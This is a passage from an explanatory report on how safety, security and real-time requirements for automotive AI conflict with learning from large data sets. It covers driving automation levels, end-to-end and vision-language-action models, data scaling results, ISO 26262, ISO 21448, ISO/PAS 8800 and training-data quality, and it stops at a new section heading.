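# Safety, security and real-time requirements for AI in cars, and how they conflict with learning from large data sets

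## What cars demand of AI and how driving software learns

Cars use artificial intelligence (AI) mainly to interpret data from their cameras and other sensors and to choose how to steer, accelerate and brake. The simplest systems warn a human driver or brake in an emergency, while the most advanced replace the driver. A mistake by either kind can kill someone, so engineers and regulators require the software to be safe, secure and able to work in real time. Safe software very rarely causes harm, either through a fault or because it isn't good enough at its task. Secure software withstands people who try to make it fail. Software that works in real time produces its output soon enough to change what the car does.

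The most capable driving software now relies mainly on what it learns from very large collections of recorded driving, rather than on rules that programmers wrote, and it has become much better as a result. But learned software is hard to specify, slow to run and open to new forms of attack, and its makers replace it often. Each of these makes it harder to meet at least one of the safety, security and real-time requirements.

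### Who is driving

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving features into six levels. At Level 0 a human does all the driving. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance systems. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 system does both, but the human still watches the road and supervises. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task while it is active, and is called an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 system may ask a person to take over, and can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person to take over when it drives under stated conditions, and a Level 5 system is not limited to those conditions.

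Those conditions form the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances for which the maker designed the system. One feature's ODD might cover only traffic jams on motorways, while another's might cover a single city centre.

The levels describe how driving is divided between the human and the system, not how well the system performs. Automatic emergency braking falls outside them because it intervenes only for a moment, so a car with excellent emergency braking and no other automation is still at Level 0. For an ADS, by contrast, avoiding crashes is part of the driving task.

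Both kinds of product are on the market. Walford (2026), in the trade-press series *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Mercedes-Benz chose December 2026 to start an early-access programme in California for MB.Drive Assist Pro, which assists a supervising driver from starting point to destination. In December Walford also reported that a fully driverless service had just opened on the Las Vegas Strip and that robotaxi fleets were growing on three continents.

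### From sensors to brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) along a city street when a pedestrian steps out from between parked vehicles. With a firm deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, which a dry road allows, the car needs about 12 metres to stop once the brakes are fully on (13.9² ÷ 16). The distance it travels before then adds to the total stopping distance.

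*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens before then as a chain of sensing, perception, planning, control and actuation. Cameras record text and colour, including the state of a traffic light. Many cars add radar, which measures speed and works in rain and fog, and some add lidar, which measures three-dimensional shape with laser pulses. Perception software combines these signals into a model of the surroundings, which includes objects with their positions and speeds and a map of the free road. Planning software predicts where the pedestrian and everyone else will go and chooses a trajectory, which is a series of positions, each with a time. Control software converts the trajectory into steering angle and brake pressure, and the actuators carry out the steering and braking. The cycle repeats many times a second.

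Finding free road is easier than judging how to drive on it. Ullrich and colleagues compare two scenes in which the perception system detects similar stretches of free road. On a motorway, beside a queue of traffic, the car may reasonably drive on. On a street between a school and a waiting school bus, just after lessons have ended, children may run out from behind parked cars, and even the legal speed may be too fast. A careful human driver would slow down there before any pedestrian appeared.

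### Modules, end-to-end models and language

In a modular design, each stage of the driving software is a separate program, and engineers define the format in which it passes results to the next. For example, the detector might send a pedestrian's position and velocity to the planner, where a hand-written rule might then command braking. Most modular systems now use trained networks for some stages, especially perception, but people still design the interfaces. These interfaces make faults easier to locate. They also let engineers check and update one module without securing the entire system again, provided that the module meets its specification.

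In their survey of the field, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider the same interfaces the weak point. A detector may score well on a detection metric that has little to do with good planning, and the planner works from a delayed summary that omits much of what the sensors recorded. For example, a message that holds only position and velocity leaves out a pedestrian's glance toward the traffic.

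An end-to-end model is one trained model that maps sensor data to a driving plan. Developers train all its layers together to improve the plan, so an error in the plan leads to corrections in both the layers that process camera images and those that choose a path. Early examples turned camera images straight into steering commands. Many current ones keep some internal structure, such as a bird's-eye view of the scene, and Guan and colleagues count them as end-to-end because the driving objective shapes that structure. Developers don't have to decide in advance which features of a street matter, but this leaves them without a list of those features to check the model against.

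A vision-language-action (VLA) model is an end-to-end model, built on a language model, that can reason in words before it outputs a trajectory. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes the general form as a = H(F(x)), where x is the inputs (camera images, the car's speed, perhaps an instruction such as "turn left"), F is a large network that processes images and text together, and H is a smaller part that converts the result into an action a, such as a list of waypoints. VLA models are attractive because F acquires general knowledge before it is trained on driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lane may be physically clear, but a component trained on language and images can still signal that the car should turn around.

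Reasoning in words takes time, so some developers pair a slow language-based model that gives guidance with a fast planner that produces the trajectory. Hu and colleagues call this a dual-system design. The driving also may not follow the verbal reasoning closely. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) raises this problem and introduces a data set of a thousand nine-second scenarios with a focus on rare events.

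Companies disagree about how far to take end-to-end learning. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems. Waymo has replaced many small models with fewer large ones. It trains the parts jointly but keeps readable intermediate results, such as objects and road layout, and has a separate layer check every proposed trajectory. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo has driven more than 200 million driverless miles, which gives that judgement weight. But it would also benefit if regulators adopted a standard that newer rivals could not easily meet, and Axios treats the question as open.

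### Why more data made driving better

Training sets a model's internal numbers, called weights, from examples. It happens in data centres and has no real-time deadline. Inference means running the trained model on new input. A car does this on its onboard computer while driving, and must finish in time to react to hazards such as a pedestrian ahead. Waymo's largest models are too big to run on board in real time, so the company trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what the large ones do.

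The simplest way to train a driving model is to have it imitate recorded driving. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the chip maker NVIDIA, used a deliberately simple model that receives a camera image, the car's current motion and a route instruction. The model outputs 15 points that trace the car's path over the next three seconds. Training adjusts the weights until those points lie close to the path the recorded car took.

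They trained this model on ten data sets, each twice the size of the one before, from 16 hours of driving to 8,192. With the largest, the last of the 15 points lay on average 0.91 metres from the true position, in regions that the training data did not include. Across the series the error E followed a curve of the form

E(x) = ε + βxᶜ

where x is the number of hours, β is a constant, c is about −0.4 and ε is the error that would remain with unlimited data. With that exponent, doubling the data removes roughly a quarter of the error above ε. The returns therefore shrink fast. From 8,192 hours, by the same fit, a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours and a 5% improvement about 273,000. A larger network reached the same accuracy with only some 3,000 hours, but a larger network also needs more computation for every image.

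A model can predict recorded paths well and still drive badly. An open-loop test compares the model's output with a recording, in which nothing reacts to the model. In a closed-loop test, the output moves the car, usually in a simulator, and this changes the model's next input. When Naumann and colleagues tested their models in a simulator, on motorways with little traffic, driving improved only up to 256 hours of training data. With more data, the predictions kept improving, but the car still left the drivable area about once per kilometre.

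Waymo's results were more encouraging. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) drew on 447,000 hours of driving and found that performance improved as a power law of the computation used for training, including in closed-loop tests. As computation increased, the best results came from enlarging the model one and a half times as fast as the data set. The two studies are hard to compare because the Waymo model took a map and the tracks of road users as input, while NVIDIA's took raw camera images. Together they still give reasonable support to the case for more data, although a lower prediction error does not by itself mean better driving.

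The kind of data matters as well as the amount. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which presents a VLA model from NVIDIA, increasing the training data from 100,000 to 500,000 video segments cut a small version's trajectory error by 13.4%. Increasing it to two million segments raised the total reduction only to 14.0%. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises earlier work by Zheng and colleagues, which found that adding rare scenarios helped more than adding randomly chosen ones.

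### The long tail and distribution shift

Most driving is monotonous. In NVIDIA's recordings, the car was keeping its lane 91.8% of the time, and only 5% of the data came from snow or ice. Driving software tends to fail in the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together cause a large share of failures.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how rare these long-tail situations are in Waymo's logs. An automated search of 6,391,012 miles found 6,888 candidate miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers rejected most of those, leaving 0.03% of the total. Encounters with pedestrians, intersections and debris on the road were among the largest groups in the resulting data set. The percentage depends heavily on how "long-tail" is defined. In the thousand-scenario data set that tests reasoning models, all night driving counts as long-tail because 88% of the scenarios take place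 by day.

Rarity in the training data is one case of distribution shift, which is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. A new city or the first snow of winter can cause it, and so can the model's own driving. If a car that learned by imitation drifts half a metre from where a human would have driven, its cameras record a view that is rare in the training data. The model's next output is then likely to be worse, and the errors compound.

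A developer who looks only at open-loop scores could ship the version of a model that hits the most pedestrians. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes repeated retraining on scenarios in which models had failed. After open-loop retraining, the pedestrian collision rate of one model, AutoVLA, rose from 0.356 to 0.749 in closed-loop simulation. Closed-loop retraining then reduced it to 0.123. The scenarios were chosen for their difficulty, so these rates are a poor guide to performance on ordinary streets.

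Engineers can detect some shifts by comparing incoming data with the training data. They know much less about how a given shift affects safety, and *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) lists this as an open question.

### Cars that send data and receive software

Connected cars help with the long tail of rare events because they can report the ones they encounter. Waymo uses software to flag poor driving in its fleet's logs, then generates better alternatives, trains on them and tests the result in simulation. It releases the new version to its cars after a safety review. Other makers collect selected recordings from customers' cars and send improved software back wirelessly, in what are called over-the-air updates.

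The car does not learn as it drives. A UN working document on AI in vehicles, summarised by the regulatory tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, rules out incremental training in the field for regulated safety systems. Retraining produces a new version of the system, which the manufacturer must validate and assess before sending it out as a controlled update. A manufacturer that improves its fleet's system every few weeks must therefore repeat the validation and assessment each time.

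### Three requirements and one pedestrian

Safety covers two dangers. The first is malfunction, such as a camera losing power or a memory error corrupting a result. Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from such faults. The second is inadequate performance, such as a car failing to detect a pedestrian carrying a large umbrella even though every part works as built. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) covers this second danger, and it suits trained models better because their errors typically occur when nothing has broken.

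Security means protecting the car against deliberate attacks. Accidents follow some statistical pattern, but an attacker looks for an input that the tests missed and can use it repeatedly. The real-time requirement is that the software must produce correct answers in time. This depends on latency, the time from a sensor reading to the output that depends on it. A low average latency is not enough, because the car could hit a pedestrian during a single unusually slow run.

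To judge whether a car is safe at 50 km/h, engineers first need to know what its software must recognise as a pedestrian and where that is specified. They also need to know how often the software may miss a pedestrian, how many kilometres of driving would show that it stays within that limit, and what would stop the car if its main computer failed halfway through braking.

Could someone make a pedestrian undetectable with a printed pattern or by tampering with the training data, or gain access to the brakes through the car's wireless connection?

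What is the longest possible time between light reaching the camera and the brakes engaging? If a larger model recognises more pedestrians but takes longer to process each image, should the car use it or a smaller one? Which of these answers will still hold after next month's update?

Several standards and rules cover different parts of these questions. The ISO standards are voluntary. The UN Regulations bind manufacturers that want approval to sell vehicles in the countries that apply them. The United States and China are not among those countries.

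| Document | Subject |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Functional safety: malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, with requirements graded by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D |
| ISO 21448 | SOTIF: harm from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI elements in road vehicles, including their training data |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity engineering over the life of a vehicle |
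| UN Regulation 155 | Approval of a vehicle's cybersecurity and of the maker's system for managing it |
| UN Regulation 156 | Approval of the way a maker manages and delivers software updates |
| UN Regulation 185 | Approval of vehicles with an automated driving system |

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted Regulation 185, its first global framework for automated driving, in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The framework requires manufacturers to manage safety over the system's whole life, test the system by credible methods and monitor it after deployment, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*. The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect at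 the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months of that date.

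## Functional safety and why a trained network is hard to specify

ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in cars, first appeared in 2011. It was written for conventional vehicles, in which a person drives and electronics do limited jobs such as firing an airbag or correcting a skid. Engineers who follow it start with what could hurt someone, break the system down into individual pieces of hardware and software, and then test from those pieces back up to the whole system. At every step they need to write down what each piece should do, which they usually can't do completely for a trained network.

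### From a hazard to a safety goal

In *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, Schildbach (2018) goes through the process in order. Engineers first define an "item", a vehicle function with at least one sensor, one controller and one actuator. They describe its behaviour and limits before choosing any hardware or software. For the car at 50 km/h, the item might be automatic braking for pedestrians.

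They then list the ways the item could malfunction, with the help of guide words. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) uses four for driverless vehicles in a depot: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. For braking, these describe a car that doesn't brake, one that brakes too hard or for no reason, one that brakes too weakly, and one that releases the brakes halfway through.

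A malfunction causes harm only in some situations, so the engineers pair each malfunction with driving situations and rate every pair on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently). It measures how often the car is in the situation, not how often the malfunction occurs.
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). It reflects whether an average driver, or someone else at risk, could still prevent the harm.

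The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). If none of them is zero, engineers can add them up. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest grade, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum, or a zero in any rating, gives "quality management" (QM), meaning ordinary engineering practice is enough.

Suppose a driverless car fails to brake for the pedestrian. The impact could kill (S3), the car drives in cities all the time (E4), and nobody on board can take over (C3). The sum is 10, so the grade is ASIL D. With a supervising driver, engineers might argue for C2, which gives ASIL C, or C1, which gives ASIL B. The grade also depends heavily on how they describe the situation. City driving is E4, but pedestrians step out within 20 metres of the car far less often, and a rating of E2 would lower the driverless car's grade from D to B.

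Such judgements are hard to reproduce. *SAFARI* (2026) tests language models on hazard analysis and compares them with a few fixed rules, such as assigning severity S3 whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is at risk. The rules scored 0.171 on the ASIL and the best of 18 model configurations scored 0.261, so neither closely matched the reference grades.

Unnecessary braking is also a hazard, because the car behind may not stop in time. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists some kinds of unwanted braking as examples of ASIL D and others as ASIL C. The ratings differ partly because of severity. Engineers can estimate severity from the change in speed that a collision would cause, as *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes. A bump in a slow queue may cause bruises, but a collision with a lorry after a full stop on a motorway can be fatal.

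For each hazardous event, the engineers write a safety goal, usually to prevent the malfunction or make it less harmful. Here they need at least two: the car must brake for a pedestrian in its path, and it must not brake hard without cause. These goals conflict because a more sensitive detector misses fewer pedestrians but mistakes more shadows for them. Switching the function off after a fault, the traditional remedy, prevents unwanted braking but leaves a driverless car unable to brake for pedestrians.

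Safety goals also have deadlines. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that the time to detect a fault and reach a safe state must be shorter than the time from the fault to the hazardous event. Suppose a car travelling at 13.9 metres per second needs 12 metres to stop, and its braking computer fails just as a pedestrian appears 20 metres ahead. A backup then has 8 metres, or a little under 0.6 seconds, to detect the failure, find the pedestrian and apply the brakes fully.

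### From the goal to code and tests

Engineers derive requirements from each goal, first for the function, then for its technical design, and finally for individual hardware and software components. Each requirement inherits the highest ASIL of the requirements above it, although engineers may lower the ASIL by splitting the work between redundant, sufficiently independent channels. Programs that share a computer must all meet the highest ASIL assigned to any of them unless engineers can show freedom from interference.

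The development plan is V-shaped. Requirements become more detailed down the left side, and on the right side engineers test each level against the requirements opposite it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) points out that the standard requires evidence for individual software components, including written safety requirements, verification of each unit and tests of the embedded software.

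In a hand-written system, the chain may end at a short function that requests full braking when an object classed as a pedestrian is less than a stated time from collision. A reviewer can read that function, a tester can run it with times just above and just below the threshold, and an assessor can follow the paperwork from the test back to the safety goal.

### What the hardware targets cover

The failure rates in ISO 26262 apply to hardware, not to how often a car may miss a pedestrian. For ASIL D, dangerous random failures must stay below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one in 100 million hours. Engineers write this as 10 FIT, where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours.

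Two further targets concern the design of the hardware. Let λ be the total failure rate of the safety-related parts, λₛ the rate of uncontrolled faults that can violate the safety goal on their own, and λₗ the rate of faults that stay hidden until another fault combines with them. An example of a hidden fault is a dead backup computer that nobody notices until the main one fails. The single-point fault metric must be at least 99% and the latent fault metric at least 90%:

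single-point fault metric = 1 − λₛ/λ

latent fault metric = 1 − λₗ/(λ − λₛ)

If the parts have a total failure rate of 1,000 FIT, at most 10 FIT may come from faults that are dangerous on their own. Of the remaining 990, at most 99 may come from hidden faults.

In a fleet of a million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour would mean four dangerous failures a year. Schildbach considers the standard's failure rates generally too high for the public to accept automated vehicles, but adds that finished systems fail far less often than these targets allow.

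All three targets concern random hardware faults, such as a transistor that wears out. *SISSA* (2024), a study of fault monitoring in vehicles, explains that these faults follow a probability distribution, while systematic failures are hard to quantify in that way. If a network misses a pedestrian under an umbrella, the fault is systematic, because the chip does its arithmetic correctly and every car with the same software will miss the same pedestrian in the same image. A computer could therefore meet all three targets while running a network that misses one pedestrian in ten. A second computer running the same network on the same images would miss the same pedestrians.

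ISO 26262 sets no comparable target for newly developed software and relies instead on a disciplined development process. Developers may skip that process for a component with a long enough record in use. For ASIL D, the record must show less than one incident per billion hours. A network that changes every few weeks has little chance to accumulate such a record.

### Software methods that lose their meaning

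Part 6 of the standard lists software development methods and how strongly it recommends each one at each ASIL. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, which predates the current edition of the standard, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined which of these methods still work when a component is a trained model. Of the 75 methods they counted, 34 apply to individual software units, and about 40% of those 34 did not apply to a trained component at all.

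The methods that still apply mostly treat the component as a closed box, for example by testing it at the boundaries of its input range. Fault injection also still works, since engineers can break a network's connections or change its weights and observe the effect. But most of the highly recommended methods that still apply are for the lower ASILs, which cover lower-risk functions.

The lack of a complete specification is the most serious problem. A team can write "identify pedestrians" as a requirement and trace it to a hazard, but a pedestrian is hard to define fully. "An upright figure with two moving legs" excludes a wheelchair user and someone bending to pick up a phone. People seem to learn such categories partly from examples, which is also why developers use machine learning to recognize them. Salay and colleagues suggest partial specifications, such as a rule that pedestrians are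 less than nine feet tall, which would filter out some false detections. Developers must rely on the training set for the rest of the definition, and the training set is never complete.

A code reviewer may find a bug in the program that runs a network, but won't find the reason why the network overlooks umbrellas, because that lies in millions of weights. The program consists mostly of multiplication and addition, and much the same code could recognise pedestrians or cats.

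Structural coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests have run. In hand-written software, low coverage can reveal that nobody has tested the branch for night driving. In a typical neural network, nearly every image passes through the same operations, so one photograph of an empty road can bring statement coverage close to 100%. Engineers therefore can't use the figure to find which situations they have left out.

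No line of code and no single weight in a trained network is responsible for detecting pedestrians, so engineers cannot trace that requirement to a line of code. Even if someone worked out what each part of a network did, retraining it on slightly different data could change what those parts do. In their survey of safety assurance, Ullrich and colleagues similarly conclude that fine-tuning a large pre-trained network for a new task changes its weights and makes earlier proofs obsolete.

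An end-to-end model makes this worse, because it has no separate units for engineers to specify and test. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only inside individual components, with conventional programs connecting them. Several companies have since built end-to-end systems, and their assessors still face this difficulty. Where one of the standard's methods no longer fits, the three researchers proposed keeping its purpose and finding another way to achieve it. For example, the standard bans using one variable name for two things because this makes mistakes harder to see, so it could accept other ways of making a component clearer. A 2018 follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, applied this approach to each requirement in Part 6, for components trained on labelled examples.

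### Harm without a fault

ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a working system fails to detect a pedestrian. A second edition is in preparation. The scope in its catalogue entry, ISO's *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, includes gaps in the specification as well as poor performance, and excludes cyberattacks and the faults that ISO 26262 covers.

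SOTIF analysis borrows the severity and controllability scales but assigns no ASIL. If both ratings are above zero, engineers must compare the remaining risk with an acceptance criterion. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can change the outcome for a driver assistance system that allows hands-free driving on motorways. The system's perception software might mistake a nearby road for the motorway and offer the feature there. The ISO 26262 analysis rated this error S2, E2 and C2, a sum of 6, which gives only QM. The SOTIF analysis rated it S2 and C2, and so required a further assessment of the risk. The researchers, who work at the chip maker Qualcomm, conclude that a QM rating does not justify skipping SOTIF analysis of an AI component.

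An acceptance criterion can be a comparison, for example with a competent human driver, or a number. *STEAM & MoSAFE* shows how to divide a number between the situation and the system's response to it:

P(failure to brake for a pedestrian) = P(pedestrian steps out) × P(failure to brake | pedestrian steps out)

Suppose a manufacturer accepts one such failure in 100 million kilometres, and a pedestrian steps out once in 10,000 kilometres. The car may then fail in at most one of every 10,000 encounters. Unlike the hardware targets, this limit covers the network's wrong answers. It also depends on where the car drives, since the permitted failure rate per encounter is lower on streets where pedestrians step out more often.

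### How ISO/PAS 8800 divides the work

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) reports that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, and finds the fullest guidance on machine learning in ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the two older standards to AI but does not replace them, and hazard analysis is still done under those standards. For the braking example, the work divides roughly as follows.

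| What goes wrong | Where engineers look for guidance |
|---|---|
| A conventional program sends the wrong brake pressure | ISO 26262 |
| A memory fault corrupts the network's weights | ISO 26262, as adapted by ISO/PAS 8800 |
| A camera works as built but cannot see a dark coat at night | ISO 21448 |
| The network misses umbrellas because its training data contained few | ISO 21448, as extended by ISO/PAS 8800 |

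ISO/PAS 8800 organises development as a cycle. Engineers derive safety requirements for the AI system from those for the vehicle, choose a design, specify and check the data, train the model and test it. They also analyse its errors and build an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the model can't meet a requirement, they may change the vehicle around it, perhaps by adding a sensor or restricting the operational design domain (ODD). The cycle continues after sale, when the model is monitored on the road and any modified version needs new approval.

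Abbaspour and colleagues derive requirements for their hands-off feature, starting from the requirement that the car use diverse sensors to confirm that it is inside its ODD. One derived requirement is that accuracy must fall by less than 1% when the satellite position is off by five metres. The software must also compute a confidence score at least five times a second, and if the score drops below 0.80, the system must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds.

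The example shows how a vague aim can become a testable requirement, but also how hard it is to choose consistent numbers. One requirement is at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, 99% accuracy would allow 180 errors an hour, which is 1,800 times the limit of one in ten hours. The researchers present the list only as a proof of concept. They propose to test the finished system against an overall target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres, and to tighten the requirements if it falls short.

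### A battery gauge as a trial

In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) tried out ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 together on a network that estimates a car battery's charge level from voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which in extreme cases overheats and releases gas into the cabin. The team could leave out ISO 21448 because the function needs no camera or other complex sensor.

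One design places a simple conventional monitor beside the network. The monitor reads voltage and temperature and can block an estimate that might lead to overheating. Engineers can develop the monitor to a high safety grade under ISO 26262, while the network follows the process in ISO/PAS 8800. This division works only if the monitor can catch every dangerous failure of the network. Otherwise the network must meet some of the safety requirements itself.

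The team then simulated a common sensor fault by forcing single bits of the input numbers to stay at 0 or 1. Some of these faults made the estimates badly wrong, and the size of the error was hard to predict from the damage to the input. Bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature readings more than the other inputs, but the distorted temperatures affected the estimate least. One fault in the voltage reading mattered only when the battery was below about 44% charge, so a test on a nearly full battery would have missed it.

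The network in the trial had learned from only six discharge cycles and no charging, although overcharging is the main hazard, and the team left the evaluation of the monitor for later. A battery is also easier to monitor than a road scene, because voltage and temperature give early warning of overheating, while a car has no equally simple measurement that reveals a pedestrian the network has missed.

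### Process without a threshold

None of the three standards states how many pedestrians a network may miss. HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), a presentation by an engineering consultancy, describes ISO 26262 as a process framework that specifies what companies must do but not necessarily how, and criticises "tick box" mentalities in its use. A tick-box approach is more dangerous with learned software, because a company could complete every step, document it well and still ship a poor detector.

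ISO/PAS 8800 states in its introduction that AI has too many uses in vehicles, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements on process or product. Pedestrian detection supports this view. A network that misses a pedestrian in 1% of images may be excellent if the misses are scattered, because the next image arrives a fraction of a second later. But if the pedestrian's umbrella makes the network miss them in every image, the car hits the pedestrian. The effect of a miss also depends on distance, since one at 80 metres may not matter but one at 20 metres does, and on whether a second sensor detects the pedestrian.

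This is a good argument against setting one detection rate for every car, but a weak one against thresholds in general. ISO 26262 sets numerical hardware targets for very different functions by tying them to the ASIL. A standard could similarly set a tolerable rate of failure per encounter for a named function in a named ODD. ISO/PAS 8800 includes guidance on quantitative targets and on designing thresholds, but the manufacturer chooses the figure and shows that its system meets it, so two conforming cars could differ widely in how many pedestrians they miss.

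Revisions now under way could narrow that gap. ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 for revision, and on 7 October 2026 it registered the first two parts of a full ISO 8800 series. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will contain definitions and *Part 2* general requirements, while later parts will give details for methods such as machine learning. ISO 26262 is also being revised, and HORIBA MIRA expected the third edition in late 2027. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) named AI among the topics that the new edition needs to cover. A twelve-week ballot on one draft part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), opened on 14 October. The draft's scope still excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, so a limit on missed pedestrians is unlikely to come from there. A more likely source is a technical report, begun in June 2026, that DIN, the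 German standards body, lists among its projects as *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026). ISO's technical reports are not binding, but agreed metrics would at least let outsiders compare the figures that manufacturers choose.

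## The data set as a substitute for a specification

An engineer who cannot write down what a pedestrian looks like can still collect pictures of pedestrians. The training and test data then serve as the specification. The training data determines which shapes the network will treat as people, and the test data determines what counts as success, since in practice "detects pedestrians" comes to mean "finds the pedestrians in the test images". If neither set shows people under umbrellas, the network may miss every person under an umbrella and still pass the test.

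Requirements engineers write the ideal relation between a machine and its purpose as a formula, which Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply to automatic braking:

D, S ⊨ R

Here D is a set of assumptions about the world, S is the specification of the machine and R is the requirements. The formula means that if the assumptions hold and the machine meets its specification, the machine also meets the requirements. S is a document for hand-written braking logic, but for a trained network it has large gaps, and some of D is only implicit in the data. For example, a team that records only on dry days has assumed dry weather, even if nobody noticed. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, a 2025 proposal for Level 3 systems, finds that under ISO/PAS 8800 the focus of safety work moves from the implementation to the data and tools.

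### The life of a data set

ISO/PAS 8800 gives data sets their own lifecycle, much like that of safety-related software. A 2024 ISO draft lists the lifecycle's parts as safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil et al., 2025) explains what each involves.

The team first turns every safety requirement for the AI system, and every part of the operational design domain (ODD), into a requirement for the data. If the car will drive at night, the data must include night scenes. In the design step, the team decides which scenes to record on the road, which to simulate and which to make by altering existing images. It then collects, cleans and labels the data. Verification compares the result with the requirements, for example by counting the night scenes. Validation checks whether the data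 serves its purpose in realistic driving. A data set could contain all 10,000 night images the team required and still fail validation because they all show the same well-lit street. Maintenance continues after the cars are sold, as roads and vehicles change. Throughout the process, engineers ask what harm a gap in the data could cause and turn the answers into further requirements.

This process has to start from target error rates for the AI component. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already derived them from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems. Without such a rate, a team can't say how many night images are enough.

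### What makes a data set good enough

Relevant data resembles what the car's own sensors will record. Photographs taken from the pavement are plentiful, but a camera behind a windscreen seldom records people from the same angle.

A complete data set covers the whole operational design domain (ODD). Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of an incomplete set with only a few images of obstacles at close range, where failing to detect one matters most.

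Balance is about the proportions of different cases in the data set, and no choice of proportions is neutral. Data that mirrors ordinary traffic includes very few wheelchair users for the network to train on, and adding many more makes the data less representative of that traffic.

Labels must be accurate, but even well-known data sets omit objects. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled two collections of street images, KITTI and Cityscapes, and had at least 11 people judge what each object was. The new labels cover 60% more objects in KITTI and 5.1% more in Cityscapes. The KITTI figure overstates the problem, because many of the additional objects are tiny or lie in regions that its makers deliberately ignored. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class was fairly certain, the missing labels amounted to 2.4% of the original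 number in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes.

Missing labels harm both training and testing. An unlabelled pedestrian in the training data trains the network to treat similar shapes as background. If the pedestrian is in the test data, a network is penalised for detecting them but not for missing them. Penquitt and colleagues found that better labels changed the scores of detection models but mostly not their ranking. Existing labels are therefore usually good enough for choosing between two networks, but they are nowhere near accurate enough to show that a network misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000.

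Correcting label errors is slow. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, and that the automated search missed up to 66% of label errors. Careless relabelling can add more errors than it removes.

Finally, the test data must be independent of the training data, or the test will measure what the network has memorized. Successive video frames are almost identical, so a team that splits frames at random between the two sets tests the network on pedestrians it has practically seen already. Using the same streets in both sets causes a similar problem. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a study of nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two data sets for models that draw road maps. Both data sets cover the same places in training and testing, and when researchers separated the places, performance dropped significantly. In NVIDIA's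 scaling study, Naumann and colleagues avoided this overlap by grouping all drives that shared any small cell of the map and keeping each group entirely in training or testing.

### Ten conditions, ten million combinations

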